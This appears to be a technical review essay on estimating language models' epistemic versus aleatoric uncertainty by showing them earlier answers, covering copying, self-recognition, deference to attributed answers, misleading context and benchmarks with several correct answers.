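|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
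| List, one seed | 74.0% | 0.152 | 59.2% | 0.154 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0% | 0.114 | 62.3% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Answering in a list without seeds greatly reduced accuracy, and adding five seeds restored it to the level achieved by asking directly. Fine-tuning did not raise accuracy much further, but it made the long list unnecessary because Kim and colleagues could use the first prediction. They did not report accuracy for fine-tuning without seeds, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning alone would have restored accuracy.

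Adding five seeds improved calibration on TinyMMLU but made it worse on CommonsenseQA. Other models did not follow the same pattern. Five seeds made calibration worse on TinyMMLU for OLMo-3-7B and improved it on CommonsenseQA for the larger OLMo-3.1-32B. Some of these differences may be noise, since there were only 100 questions from TinyMMLU and 200 from CommonsenseQA.

Results were better by log loss, which fell on CommonsenseQA from 3.04 for direct questions to 0.88 with five seeds. Log loss heavily penalises giving the correct answer almost no probability, and probabilities from a list are less extreme. Direct questions still did better on this benchmark by the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities (0.35 compared with 0.43).

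### A stable belief, or one that the prompt created?

The accuracy figures make it hard to accept Kim and colleagues' interpretation that the settled prediction is the model's true belief, which it cannot reach at the start of a list. Llama answered 78% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when its answers came from long unseeded lists. If the settled prediction is a true belief, the model's beliefs are considerably less accurate than its direct answers. It seems more likely that the list instructions changed the predictions, and that the model then became consistent with its own altered answers.

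Kim and colleagues also state that seeding leaves the average final prediction unchanged, but the accuracy gap of 28 percentage points contradicts this. If the averages matched, accuracy would too, so the gap implies that the most probable answer changed for at least 28% of the questions. The averages would match if the seeds were the first answers of an ordinary list, but the seeds come from a different prompt, the direct question.

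The seeds may restore accuracy simply because the model copies them. Suppose the model behaves like Pólya's urn, starting with one ball for each of five seed answers. Its average prediction over all possible seeds would equal its direct prediction and would not drift, matching the accuracy and stability that Kim and colleagues observed. But for an answer with probability p, the variance between runs would be p(1 − p)/3. One third of the total variance would therefore count as epistemic for every question, regardless of the model's knowledge. With m seeds, this share would be 2/(m + 1), so it would depend only on how many seeds the tester chose.

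The instructions in the prompts could cause the opposite error. Kim and colleagues ask the model for independent samples and tell it not to condition on its previous answers. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would make the same prediction at every step, so it would appear to have no epistemic uncertainty about any question.

The urn, the obedient model and the model that forgets old tosses all have the martingale property, so the property is not sufficient for interpreting the spread between runs as ignorance, though it is necessary. The model must also treat each earlier answer as a fresh draw from the true process, and measuring drift can't establish that it does. The self-consistency loss can't establish it either, because a model could satisfy it by ignoring all earlier answers, which would remove the signal these methods measure.

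A stable average across runs is even weaker evidence, because the martingale property requires the average to stay the same after *every* particular sequence of earlier answers. The model that copies the last toss of a fair coin fails this requirement, even though its overall average stays at 50%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they also measured drift after particular sequences of up to eight answers, but only the most probable ones. They judged the runs by their average prediction, so their results do not show whether a wider spread identifies the questions a model gets wrong.

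Neither paper tested a leading model of 2026. Falck and colleagues' strongest model was GPT-4, and Kim and colleagues' largest had 32 billion parameters.

### Consistency and correctness

A model that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent. Kim and colleagues point out that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct, so it can't remove a bias or a firmly held false belief.

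A change in the average does not always make predictions worse. *B-score* (2025) describes a model that is repeatedly asked to pick a random number. The model favours some numbers when it can't see its earlier picks, but when it can, its picks even out until each of ten numbers appears about 10% of the time. This violates the martingale property, but the result is closer to what the user requested. The model evens out its picks by avoiding numbers it has already used, so they are still not independent draws.

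Even so, inconsistency often accompanies error. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to written reasoning, which a model also generates and then conditions on. It tested whether the probability a model expressed at the start predicted how that probability would change, which it should not do under the martingale property. With step-by-step reasoning, the relationship was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, so models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, the average slope was 0.037 per step, so a belief that started at 0.9 would rise by about 0.03 more per step than one that started at 0.1.

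Another language model estimated these probabilities by reading the text. Random errors in its estimates would make the slope negative, so they can't explain the result, although a systematic bias could. Larger violations were associated with less accurate forecasts, but He and colleagues did not find this link when models predicted which papers a conference would accept.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar association for stock market predictions. It measures incoherence by the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. Models differed more in coherence than in accuracy, and the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. But this comparison is between models, so it isn't a reason to trust a particular answer more when a model keeps repeating it.

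## How a model treats an answer it is shown

The estimates of ignorance assume that a model treats an answer it is shown as a fresh draw from the true process. Pair training teaches a model to do this, but an ordinary model may instead treat the answer as its own guess, text to repeat, a commitment, or an instruction. Each of these interpretations changes the estimate differently.

### Three other readings

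In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse the first of these with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, gives each box a probability of 0.5. If it sees the expert open box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there, but if it picks box 1 itself, it should stay at 0.5 because it has learned nothing. A model that treats its own pick like the expert's becomes certain of winning, whichever box it picks. They call this a *self-delusion*, and propose treating the model's output as an intervention, which reveals nothing about its causes, rather than as an observation.

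The uncertainty tests rely on the jump that this remedy removes, so they would not detect ignorance in a model that recognised the shown answer as its own.

Suppose a model gives probability r to the shown answer being a fresh draw and 1 − r to its being the model's own guess. Both sources produce the answer y with probability p(y|x), so seeing y does not change r. The new prediction is

r × (prediction after a fresh draw) + (1 − r) × p(y|x)

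and the epistemic variance shrinks from V to rV. With r = 0.5, the unknown-bias model moves from 0.5 to 0.66 instead of 0.82 after seeing heads. Its V halves, and the mutual information drops by about three quarters, from 0.32 bits to 0.075.

Copying has the opposite effect. Suppose the model repeats the shown answer with probability c and otherwise treats it as a fresh draw. If ρ is the share of the answer's variance that really comes from ignorance, the test reports a share of

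c + (1 − c)ρ

For the fair-coin model, ρ is zero, so the reported share is c. With c = 0.64, its prediction moves to 0.82 after one head, the same value as for an unknown-bias model that does not copy.

To illustrate the third reading, suppose doctors prescribe metformin to 60% of patients and sulfonylureas to 40% (invented figures), and a model's probabilities match those rates. If the model treats any answer it is shown as an instruction to repeat it, that answer's probability rises to 1. The mutual information then equals the full entropy of 0.97 bits, although the model's probabilities were already correct. A model that favors answers it has already given would respond differently depending on who gave the answer. It might raise metformin to 0.9 when "metformin" was its own earlier answer, but stay at 0.6 when the answer came from someone else. V would be 0.18 in the first case and zero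 in the second, even though the question and the model's knowledge are the same.

| How the model treats one head | Fair-coin model's next prediction | Unknown-bias model's next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Its own guess | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text to repeat (c = 0.64) | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Instruction to obey | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some models instead move away from their earlier answers, as in the random-number example from *B-score*. On hard factual questions, too, GPT-4o's most common answer made up 68% of replies in separate conversations but only 39% when it was shown its earlier replies. Since this shift occurred both where every answer was acceptable and where the model did not know the right one, it would not distinguish the two cases.

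### How strongly models repeat text

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured repetition in a model with 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They repeated a sentence and compared each word's probability in the repeat with its probability the first time. One earlier occurrence raised more than 90% of these probabilities, even when a string of random words took the place of the sentence. Further repeats raised them more, until they levelled off. The model can't have learned this simply by matching how often people repeat sentences, because immediate repeats make up about 0.02% of its training text.

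*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) later reported similar behaviour in models with up to 30 billion parameters, where a single repeated token could start it. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that converse by voice. Inserting the word "purple" made them say it more often over the next 20 seconds, and inserting it more times had a larger effect.

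A tester could measure c on something like a fair coin and solve the formula above for ρ if c were the same for every question. But Xu and colleagues found that self-reinforcement was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Self-conditioning mostly feeds back answers to which the model assigns high probability, so a correction measured on other text would probably be too small.

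Repetition may also indicate how much a model knows. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites research in which models fell back on repetition when they were unsure of a fact. If c rises as the model knows less, copying could help to rank questions by how much the model knows, but it would still make the size of the estimate wrong.

### Whether models recognise their own text

A model can treat an answer as its own only if something in the input shows that the model wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether models respond differently to text they wrote. Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, answered the same 20 prompts. G. and Lindsey then gave each model all the responses and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had lower entropy on its own responses than on those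 of any other model, so the pattern can't be explained by one model writing unusually predictable text.

The size of the difference depends on the comparison. G. and Lindsey summarise it as entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text. For Llama-3.1-70B, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but those are different kinds of text. When models read replies to the same prompts, the advantage for their own replies was 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters and close to zero at around 2 billion.

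The effect comes from training after the initial phase. The base version of OLMo-3-32B showed almost none of it. Fine-tuning on example conversations produced it only for text in the assistant's turn, the part of a chat that holds the model's replies. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text in the user's turn and to text with no chat format, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

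A model's predictions for the rest of the text become sharper after its own answer, which would not happen if the answer gave it no new information. This sharpening could inflate an estimate of ignorance based on the lowest entropy after a candidate answer. Mutual information should be less affected, because a shift that is the same for every shown answer does not change it. However, G. and Lindsey's models were continuing a reply, not answering the same question a second time, so the size of the effect in an uncertainty test is unknown.

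A model may not treat an answer as its own even when the answer is in the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey asked models to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then started the reply for them with "Haggis is". In chat models, the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the prompt itself asked about haggis. The same happened in all seven other subjects they tried, from sports to philosophers, while the base model showed the reverse. When asked, Llama-3.1-70B often correctly identified that someone else had started its reply. In the five subjects where it did so most reliably, it gave that answer a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. A model may therefore treat a candidate answer it would not have chosen as someone else's, wherever the tester puts it.

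### Attachment to a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of having given it. They asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities and recorded its probability for the option it chose. They then asked again, either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also stated the accuracy of another, fictitious model and included its advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

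An ideal Bayesian reasoner would ignore its own first answer, since it already knows everything that produced that answer. Advice from a source with accuracy a multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a) if it agrees with the answer and divides them by the same amount if it disagrees. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1, and disagreement from a source that is right 70% of the time should reduce its probability to 0.56. The table shows how far, on average, Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was above or below the ideal.

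| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. Showing it the answer, still without advice, raised its confidence by 0.21, and it never changed its mind. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency.

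The increase of 0.21 came from the model's tendency to keep its own answer, but it could easily be mistaken for a correct measurement of ignorance. These questions have one right answer, so a reliable expert's answer should raise a probability of 0.75 to nearly 1, and an increase to 0.96 would look about right. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two explanations by telling the model that the answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The effect disappeared. The model chose a different answer 33.2% of the time when the other model's answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

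Simple copying does not explain the result. In a second task, the model always correctly identified which of two numbers was even. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when they showed its actual answer.

The model gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with it. When the first answer is hidden, the advice is much like the candidate answer in a repeated prompt, except that it has a named source. The model's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have when the advice contradicted its first choice, and 1.10 times as far when the advice agreed. Candidates that conflict with the model's first choice may therefore produce much more movement than the first choice itself.

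The model even followed advice that contained no information. When a source was right only 50% of the time on two-option questions, the model still usually switched to the source's answer if its own initial confidence was below 0.77. For sources with accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96, whereas an ideal reasoner would switch only below 0.6 and 0.7. The model was less likely to switch when its initial confidence was higher, as a test of ignorance requires. But the marginal prediction already shows the initial confidence, so the test adds information only if the model's predictions move by different amounts on questions with the *same* initial confidence.

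### Correct and misleading context

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* showed three models whole passages instead of single answers. The models answered questions from two standard datasets with no passage, with a correct one, or with one that GPT-4.1-mini had written to mislead them. The study sampled 15 answers per question in each condition. It counted a model as mostly right on a question if more than 60% of its answers were correct, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

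With correct passages, many questions went from being answered mostly wrong to mostly right, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell. Misleading passages had the opposite effect on correctness but did not raise the uncertainty, which for Gemma3-12B became lower still. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as the US president. When given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named him instead and assigned higher raw scores to the tokens it chose.

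That study estimated epistemic uncertainty from the size of those raw scores, treating large scores as strong evidence. A passage that states an answer raises the scores whether or not the answer is true, so a low uncertainty estimate after the model reads it mainly reflects the passage. Comparing predictions before and after reading would reveal the change, but it would count as ignorance even though the model had answered correctly in most of its samples without the passage. The prompt also told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources, so some of their apparent gullibility may be obedience to that instruction.

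Other research suggests that the instruction is only part of the explanation. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the prompt allowed models to use their own knowledge. After reading a false context, a Qwen model was right on only 8.2% of the questions it could answer correctly alone, and a Llama model on 12.0%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ClashEval, in which models replaced a correct answer with a false one from a retrieved document in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when the false answer was less plausible. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), whether a model accepts the context's claim also depends on how prominent the subject is in the training data and how firmly the context states the claim.

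Some of these influences are more useful than others for testing what a model does not know. Resistance to a shown answer that grows with the subject's prominence is useful, since models tend to know more about prominent subjects. Sensitivity to phrasing is not useful, because the tester chooses the phrasing. Plausibility is harder to classify. A model can reject an absurd answer without knowing the right one, so its resistance is evidence of knowledge only if the shown answer is plausible.

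### Who gave the answer, and in which turn

Anyone testing a chat model must attribute the shown answer to someone, if only by where they put it. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) varied the attribution while keeping the answer the same. They asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then repeated each dilemma with a planted rating that the model had not favoured. The table shows how often three of the models then gave the planted rating a higher probability than their original choice.

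| Model | Attributed to the model itself | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Much of this was due to the word "your" in the prompt. GPT-4o adopted the planted rating in 80.6% of cases when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", but in only 13.3% without "your". The other five models adopted a rating presented as their own earlier answer in only 12% to 42% of cases. For GPT-5.4, which had the lowest rate, the attribution made little difference.

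Moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so these rates may not apply to factual questions. But *Who Flips?* (2026) found a similar effect with counterarguments to models' answers. Every model tested abandoned its answer more often when told that it had written the counterargument itself. The increase averaged 7.1 percentage points across models. Within the Qwen family, it was 18.7 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.9 at 35 billion.

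A model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer appears in the assistant's turn or the user's, even when no words name its source. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each option of a multiple-choice question in one turn or the other and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they expressed their confidence. For GPT-5.2, the increase was 8 to 22 points.

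Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also added up each model's confidence in the four options. The totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the answer was shown in the user's turn and from 198% to 315% when it was shown in the assistant's. They interpreted any excess over 100% as overconfidence, which is correct if a shown answer is not evidence. If the shown answer is a fresh draw, however, the total should exceed 100% whenever the model is ignorant. For example, the unknown-bias model gives heads a probability of 0.82 after heads and tails a probability of 0.82 after tails, which add up to 164%. Ignorance about the question does not explain why the total depends on the turn in which the answer is shown.

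Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models also correct mistakes less often in their own turn than in the user's. Tsui inserted the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, into either turn and measured how often 14 models still reached the right answer. On average, their success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in the assistant's turn. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of a user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the knowledge but did not use it. Tsui attributes this to training conversations, which rarely show an assistant correcting itself. A tester who places a false candidate answer in the assistant's turn may therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the correct one.

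Attributing the answer to the user or to another model avoids this attachment, but the model may then give the answer too little weight. Kumaran and colleagues' model was unaffected by an agreeing answer from another model of unknown accuracy, even though its own answers were wrong on about a quarter of such questions. It would be best to attribute the answer to a reliable, independent source, such as a second expert who answered the same question separately. That wording would come closest to the data used in pair training, but none of these studies tried it.

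### What testers have and have not compared

The separator between two copies of a prompt is the only one of these choices that researchers have varied within an uncertainty test. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the choice of separator made a large difference, but they used models without a chat format. In a chat model, the markers between turns act as separators and also identify the speaker. No one has tested whether a document break, a new turn or a new conversation works best for chat models.

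The experiments on attribution and turns measured confidence, corrections and changes of mind, but not whether one arrangement is better than another at separating questions the model can't answer from questions with several right answers. This would be easy to test with existing methods, by computing the mutual information for the same questions with the answer attributed in turn to the model, the user and an independent expert. If the ranking of questions changed with the attribution, the estimate would measure deference at least as much as knowledge.

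Base models appear to have an advantage because they show little self-recognition and their probabilities are better calibrated. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison, training for conversation raised the average calibration error by 13 percentage points, and using the chat format added almost three more. But base models readily copy answers they are shown, and without a chat format there is no standard way to indicate who gave an answer. No study appears to have directly compared the base and chat versions of one model in the same uncertainty test.

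Models that reason at length before answering may need separate treatment. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models carrying out a long series of simple steps made more mistakes when their earlier output contained mistakes, and that larger models were no less prone to this. One error in a long run of self-generated answers could likewise make later answers worse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that letting the model reason first removed the effect. However, a model that works out each answer afresh may also ignore the earlier answers entirely, and its predictions would then stay the same however little it knew.

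## Tests on questions with several correct answers, and comparison with other estimates

A conditional prediction is only useful if it gives information that the marginal prediction does not. Most benchmarks can't test whether it does, because each question has only one correct answer.

### Why single-answer questions are not a test

A question with one correct answer has no aleatoric uncertainty to separate out, and Tomov and colleagues prove that plain entropy already tracks the model's error on such questions. With ten possible answers, a prediction with an entropy of 2 bits can't give any answer a probability above about 0.66, so its error is at least 0.6 bits whichever answer is correct. Low entropy indicates low error only on average. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.5 nats, and half of its predictions give one answer a probability of at least 0.99. Each mistake among these confident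 predictions adds at least 4.6 nats of loss, so at most 22% of them can be wrong.

Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a high value also guarantees a large error on these questions. A good result on such a benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a method can recognise a question with several correct answers. Sharma and David's programming problems had the same limitation. The benchmarks also contain more ambiguous questions than their users assume. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia benchmark, are ambiguous.

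### Rival estimates and what they cost

Semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, is the usual point of comparison. It does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

For an ensemble of language models, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the estimate is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the same as for the unknown-bias model. Training several large language models is too expensive for most purposes, but testers can combine existing ones. An ensemble can also reveal errors that a single model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* found that, among questions a model answered consistently, models disagreed with one another more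 when the answer was wrong.

The alternative that takes the least computation is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues proposed this in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The tester shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability the model gives to the word "True". Later versions ask the model to state a probability in words. Like conditional prediction, this method conditions on an earlier answer, but it asks the model to judge that answer instead of predicting another one. In principle it should work well on questions with several correct answers, since "metformin" and "sulfonylureas" can both be true.

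| Estimate | What it requires | Work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers and a way to group them by meaning | 10 answers, 45 comparisons |
| Ensemble of three models | Models that make different errors, and grouping | 30 answers, 435 comparisons |
| Self-judgement | One answer, and ideally the probability of "True" | One answer, one extra query |
| Dependence between successive answers | Sampled answers, grouping, and probabilities for text the tester supplies | 10 answers, 45 comparisons, 100 conditional probabilities |
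| Pair training | Two independent answers to each training question, and a round of training | One answer, scored twice |

(The figures assume ten samples per model for the methods that use sampling.)

### Estimating true distributions from Wikipedia

Testing the separation requires questions with several correct answers and the true probability of each answer. Tomov and colleagues built two such datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, from existing collections of questions with lists of accepted answers. They used a language model to rephrase each question as a request for a single answer, for example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

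They then estimated the true distribution from how often English Wikipedia states each answer:

1. Extract a keyword from the question, here the fire triangle.
2. Find every passage that contains both the keyword and a given answer.
3. Have a language model check whether the passage really states the fact.
4. Divide the count for each answer by the total for all answers.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The finished MAQA\* dataset has 468 questions with an average entropy of 1.11 nats, and the finished AmbigQA\* dataset has 2,553 with an average of 0.64 nats.

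The reasoning behind the counts is that a language model imitates its training data, so an ideal model would give each answer as often as it appears in the data. Wikipedia stands in for training data that developers don't publish. In support of this, models' predictions were closer to the estimated distributions for facts that Wikipedia mentions more often.

But how often an answer is mentioned can differ from how often people would give it. Encyclopedia articles tend to name all three components of the fire triangle together, so their counts are nearly equal, while people asked for just one might mostly say oxygen. For a question about diabetes drugs, the counts would reflect how much people write about each drug rather than how often doctors prescribe it. Small counts also add noise. With 88 mentions in total, a share of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.05. Because Tomov and colleagues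 dropped every question with an answer that had no mentions, the datasets probably contain too few obscure facts, which models know least about.

The researchers repeated the counts on two large collections of training text and got distributions similar to those from Wikipedia. Semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B scored 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 on MAQA\* with the three sources. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to something peculiar to Wikipedia, but all three sets of counts rely on answers and keywords appearing together, so they could share a bias. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these distributions even with unlimited data.

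A further difficulty concerns models tuned to follow instructions, which gave the same answer every time to most questions. Suppose such a model always answers "heat". Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to correct answers that never appear in the samples, so the model's error is

0.35 ln(0.35/1) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.01) + 0.29 ln(0.29/0.01) = 1.9 nats

This error is as large as that of a model that gives the only correct answer to a trivia question a probability of 0.15. Yet the first model's answer is always right, and it may have learned the other two components perfectly well. The error is real if the aim is to match the distribution, but a user who needs one correct answer would not notice it.

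### Near-random results, with and without an earlier answer

The table shows how well each estimate ranked questions by the model's true error, KL(q‖p). The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the larger error, so random ranking would score 0.5. The ranges cover base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B.

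| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Dependence between successive answers | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble of the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

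Every family of methods did well on TriviaQA and far worse on the other two datasets. The ensemble, the most consistent method on TriviaQA, performed at chance on MAQA\*. The linear probe did best there, but Tomov and colleagues gave it an advantage by training it on examples of the true errors.

The estimates' scores fell steadily as the true distribution became more spread out, and on the most ambiguous questions many estimates were higher when the error was smaller. This is expected for entropy, because when the correct answers are about equally likely, a spread-out prediction is nearly right and a concentrated one is wrong. Someone who doesn't know how many correct answers a question has therefore can't tell whether high entropy indicates a large or a small error.

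One of the tested methods does condition on an earlier answer: iterative prompting, which measures the mutual information between successive answers. Tomov and colleagues sampled ten answers, told the model that each in turn was "a possible answer" to the question, and asked the question again. On AmbigQA\*, the method never beat semantic entropy for any of the six models. On MAQA\*, its largest advantage was 0.05, for the base version of Gemma 3 12B. A comparison of four sizes of Gemma 3 on MAQA\* is slightly more encouraging:

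| Gemma 3 model | Semantic entropy | Dependence between successive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 12B | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 27B | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The extra prompts helped most where entropy was least useful, but 0.57 is still close to chance, and AmbigQA\* showed no such pattern. Tomov and colleagues attribute the decline with model size to differences in knowledge. Small models often don't know any correct answer and spread their guesses widely, so their entropy tends to be high when their errors are large.

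Copying could explain why iterative prompting and semantic entropy scored so similarly. If a model repeats the answer it has just seen with probability 0.3, whatever the question, and otherwise predicts as before, the mutual information is 0.05 nats for two equally likely answers and 0.26 nats for ten. In this case, it rises with the number of answers the model considers possible, as entropy does, and adds no information beyond entropy about what the model knows. The prompt's wording may also matter. It presents the earlier answer as "a possible answer" rather than an independent expert's reply, and this may even suggest that there are other answers.

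Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the same method on Qwen3-14B and got a much worse result. They measured whether a score identifies wrong answers, counting any answer on the list as correct. They used the *prediction rejection ratio*, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. On AmbigQA, the source of AmbigQA\*, iterative prompting scored 0.014 and semantic entropy 0.421. On TriviaQA, where the two methods had been nearly equal in Tomov and colleagues' test, iterative prompting scored 0.204 and semantic entropy 0.641. The cause of the disagreement is unclear, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small classifier on each score before evaluating it, and the two tests also differed in their models and in details of the method.

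They also found a partial remedy that requires no conditional predictions. A second small classifier estimated whether each question was ambiguous, and the system used this estimate to decide how to interpret the uncertainty score. On AmbigQA, this raised the result for semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513, but the result for iterative prompting only to 0.078.

### Matched questions that isolate the source of uncertainty

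MAQA\* and TriviaQA differ in subject and difficulty as well as in the number of correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) removes most of these differences by using three versions of each question. The first has one correct answer, so only missing knowledge can cause uncertainty. The second has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, so the right response is to ask for clarification. For example, a question about the first club to win three named European football competitions refers instead to "all three of those tournaments". GPT-5 drafted the versions, and human annotators checked and edited them, which left 539 complete triplets.

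The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. It too used the prediction rejection ratio, but stopped rejecting answers at 75%. For an underspecified question, any direct answer counted as an error. The table shows averages over the five models for four of the scores. (*Semantic density* measures how much of the probability of the sampled answers lies close in meaning to the model's main answer.)

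| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus underspecified questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence in its own answer | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 averages fell when questions had several correct answers or lacked essential information. In the first case, they fell because a model that has learned N equally good answers gives each a probability of 1/N, so correct answers look uncertain. In the second, models almost always picked one interpretation and kept to it, which made their answers look certain even when they were wrong.

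Uncertainty estimates worsened most for strong models when questions had several correct answers. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B, but rose from 0.611 to 0.640 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that the smaller model may have learned only one correct answer and keep giving it, which fits the trend with size in the Gemma models. An incomplete list of accepted answers could also contribute, because a strong model is more likely to give a correct answer that the list omits. This probably isn't the main cause, since models were about as accurate on questions with several correct answers as on those with one.

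Self-judgement fell furthest, although it should have been the least affected. GPT-4.1's stated confidence predicted its errors very well on questions with one correct answer (0.855), but much less well on those with several (0.295). For Llama 3.3 70B, the score fell from 0.764 to 0.076. One possible reason is that a model asked whether its answer is correct compares it with other answers it might have given, and lowers its confidence when they seem just as good. In a smaller test on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, scores also fell as further sources of uncertainty were added.

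None of the 16 methods measures how a model's prediction of a second answer changes when the model is given a first one. The method based on stated confidence shows the model its own answer, but only to ask the model to judge it. The results therefore show how badly these methods do, but they don't test whether conditional predictions would do better.

The triplets would make a good test of that. A model that treats a shown answer as a fresh draw should change its prediction a lot on single-answer questions it can't answer, and very little on questions whose several answers it knows. How it should treat an underspecified question depends on who is imagined to be answering. If two experts both know which tournaments the user means, their answers agree, and the model's uncertainty is epistemic. The uncertainty is aleatoric if each expert has to guess separately, because their answers then vary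 independently. A tester would have to specify in the prompt which case applies.

### High mutual information without error

Tomov and colleagues also object in principle that an ensemble's mutual information can be high when its error is zero. Suppose an ensemble has three models, each certain of a different answer. Its mutual information is 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three answers. But if the three answers are equally likely, the ensemble's average prediction is exactly right and its error is zero. Any ensemble, however large its mutual information, has zero error if the true distribution equals its average prediction.

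The proposition is about ensembles, but a single model's conditional predictions can have the same problem, for example, when the unknown-bias model is given a fair coin.

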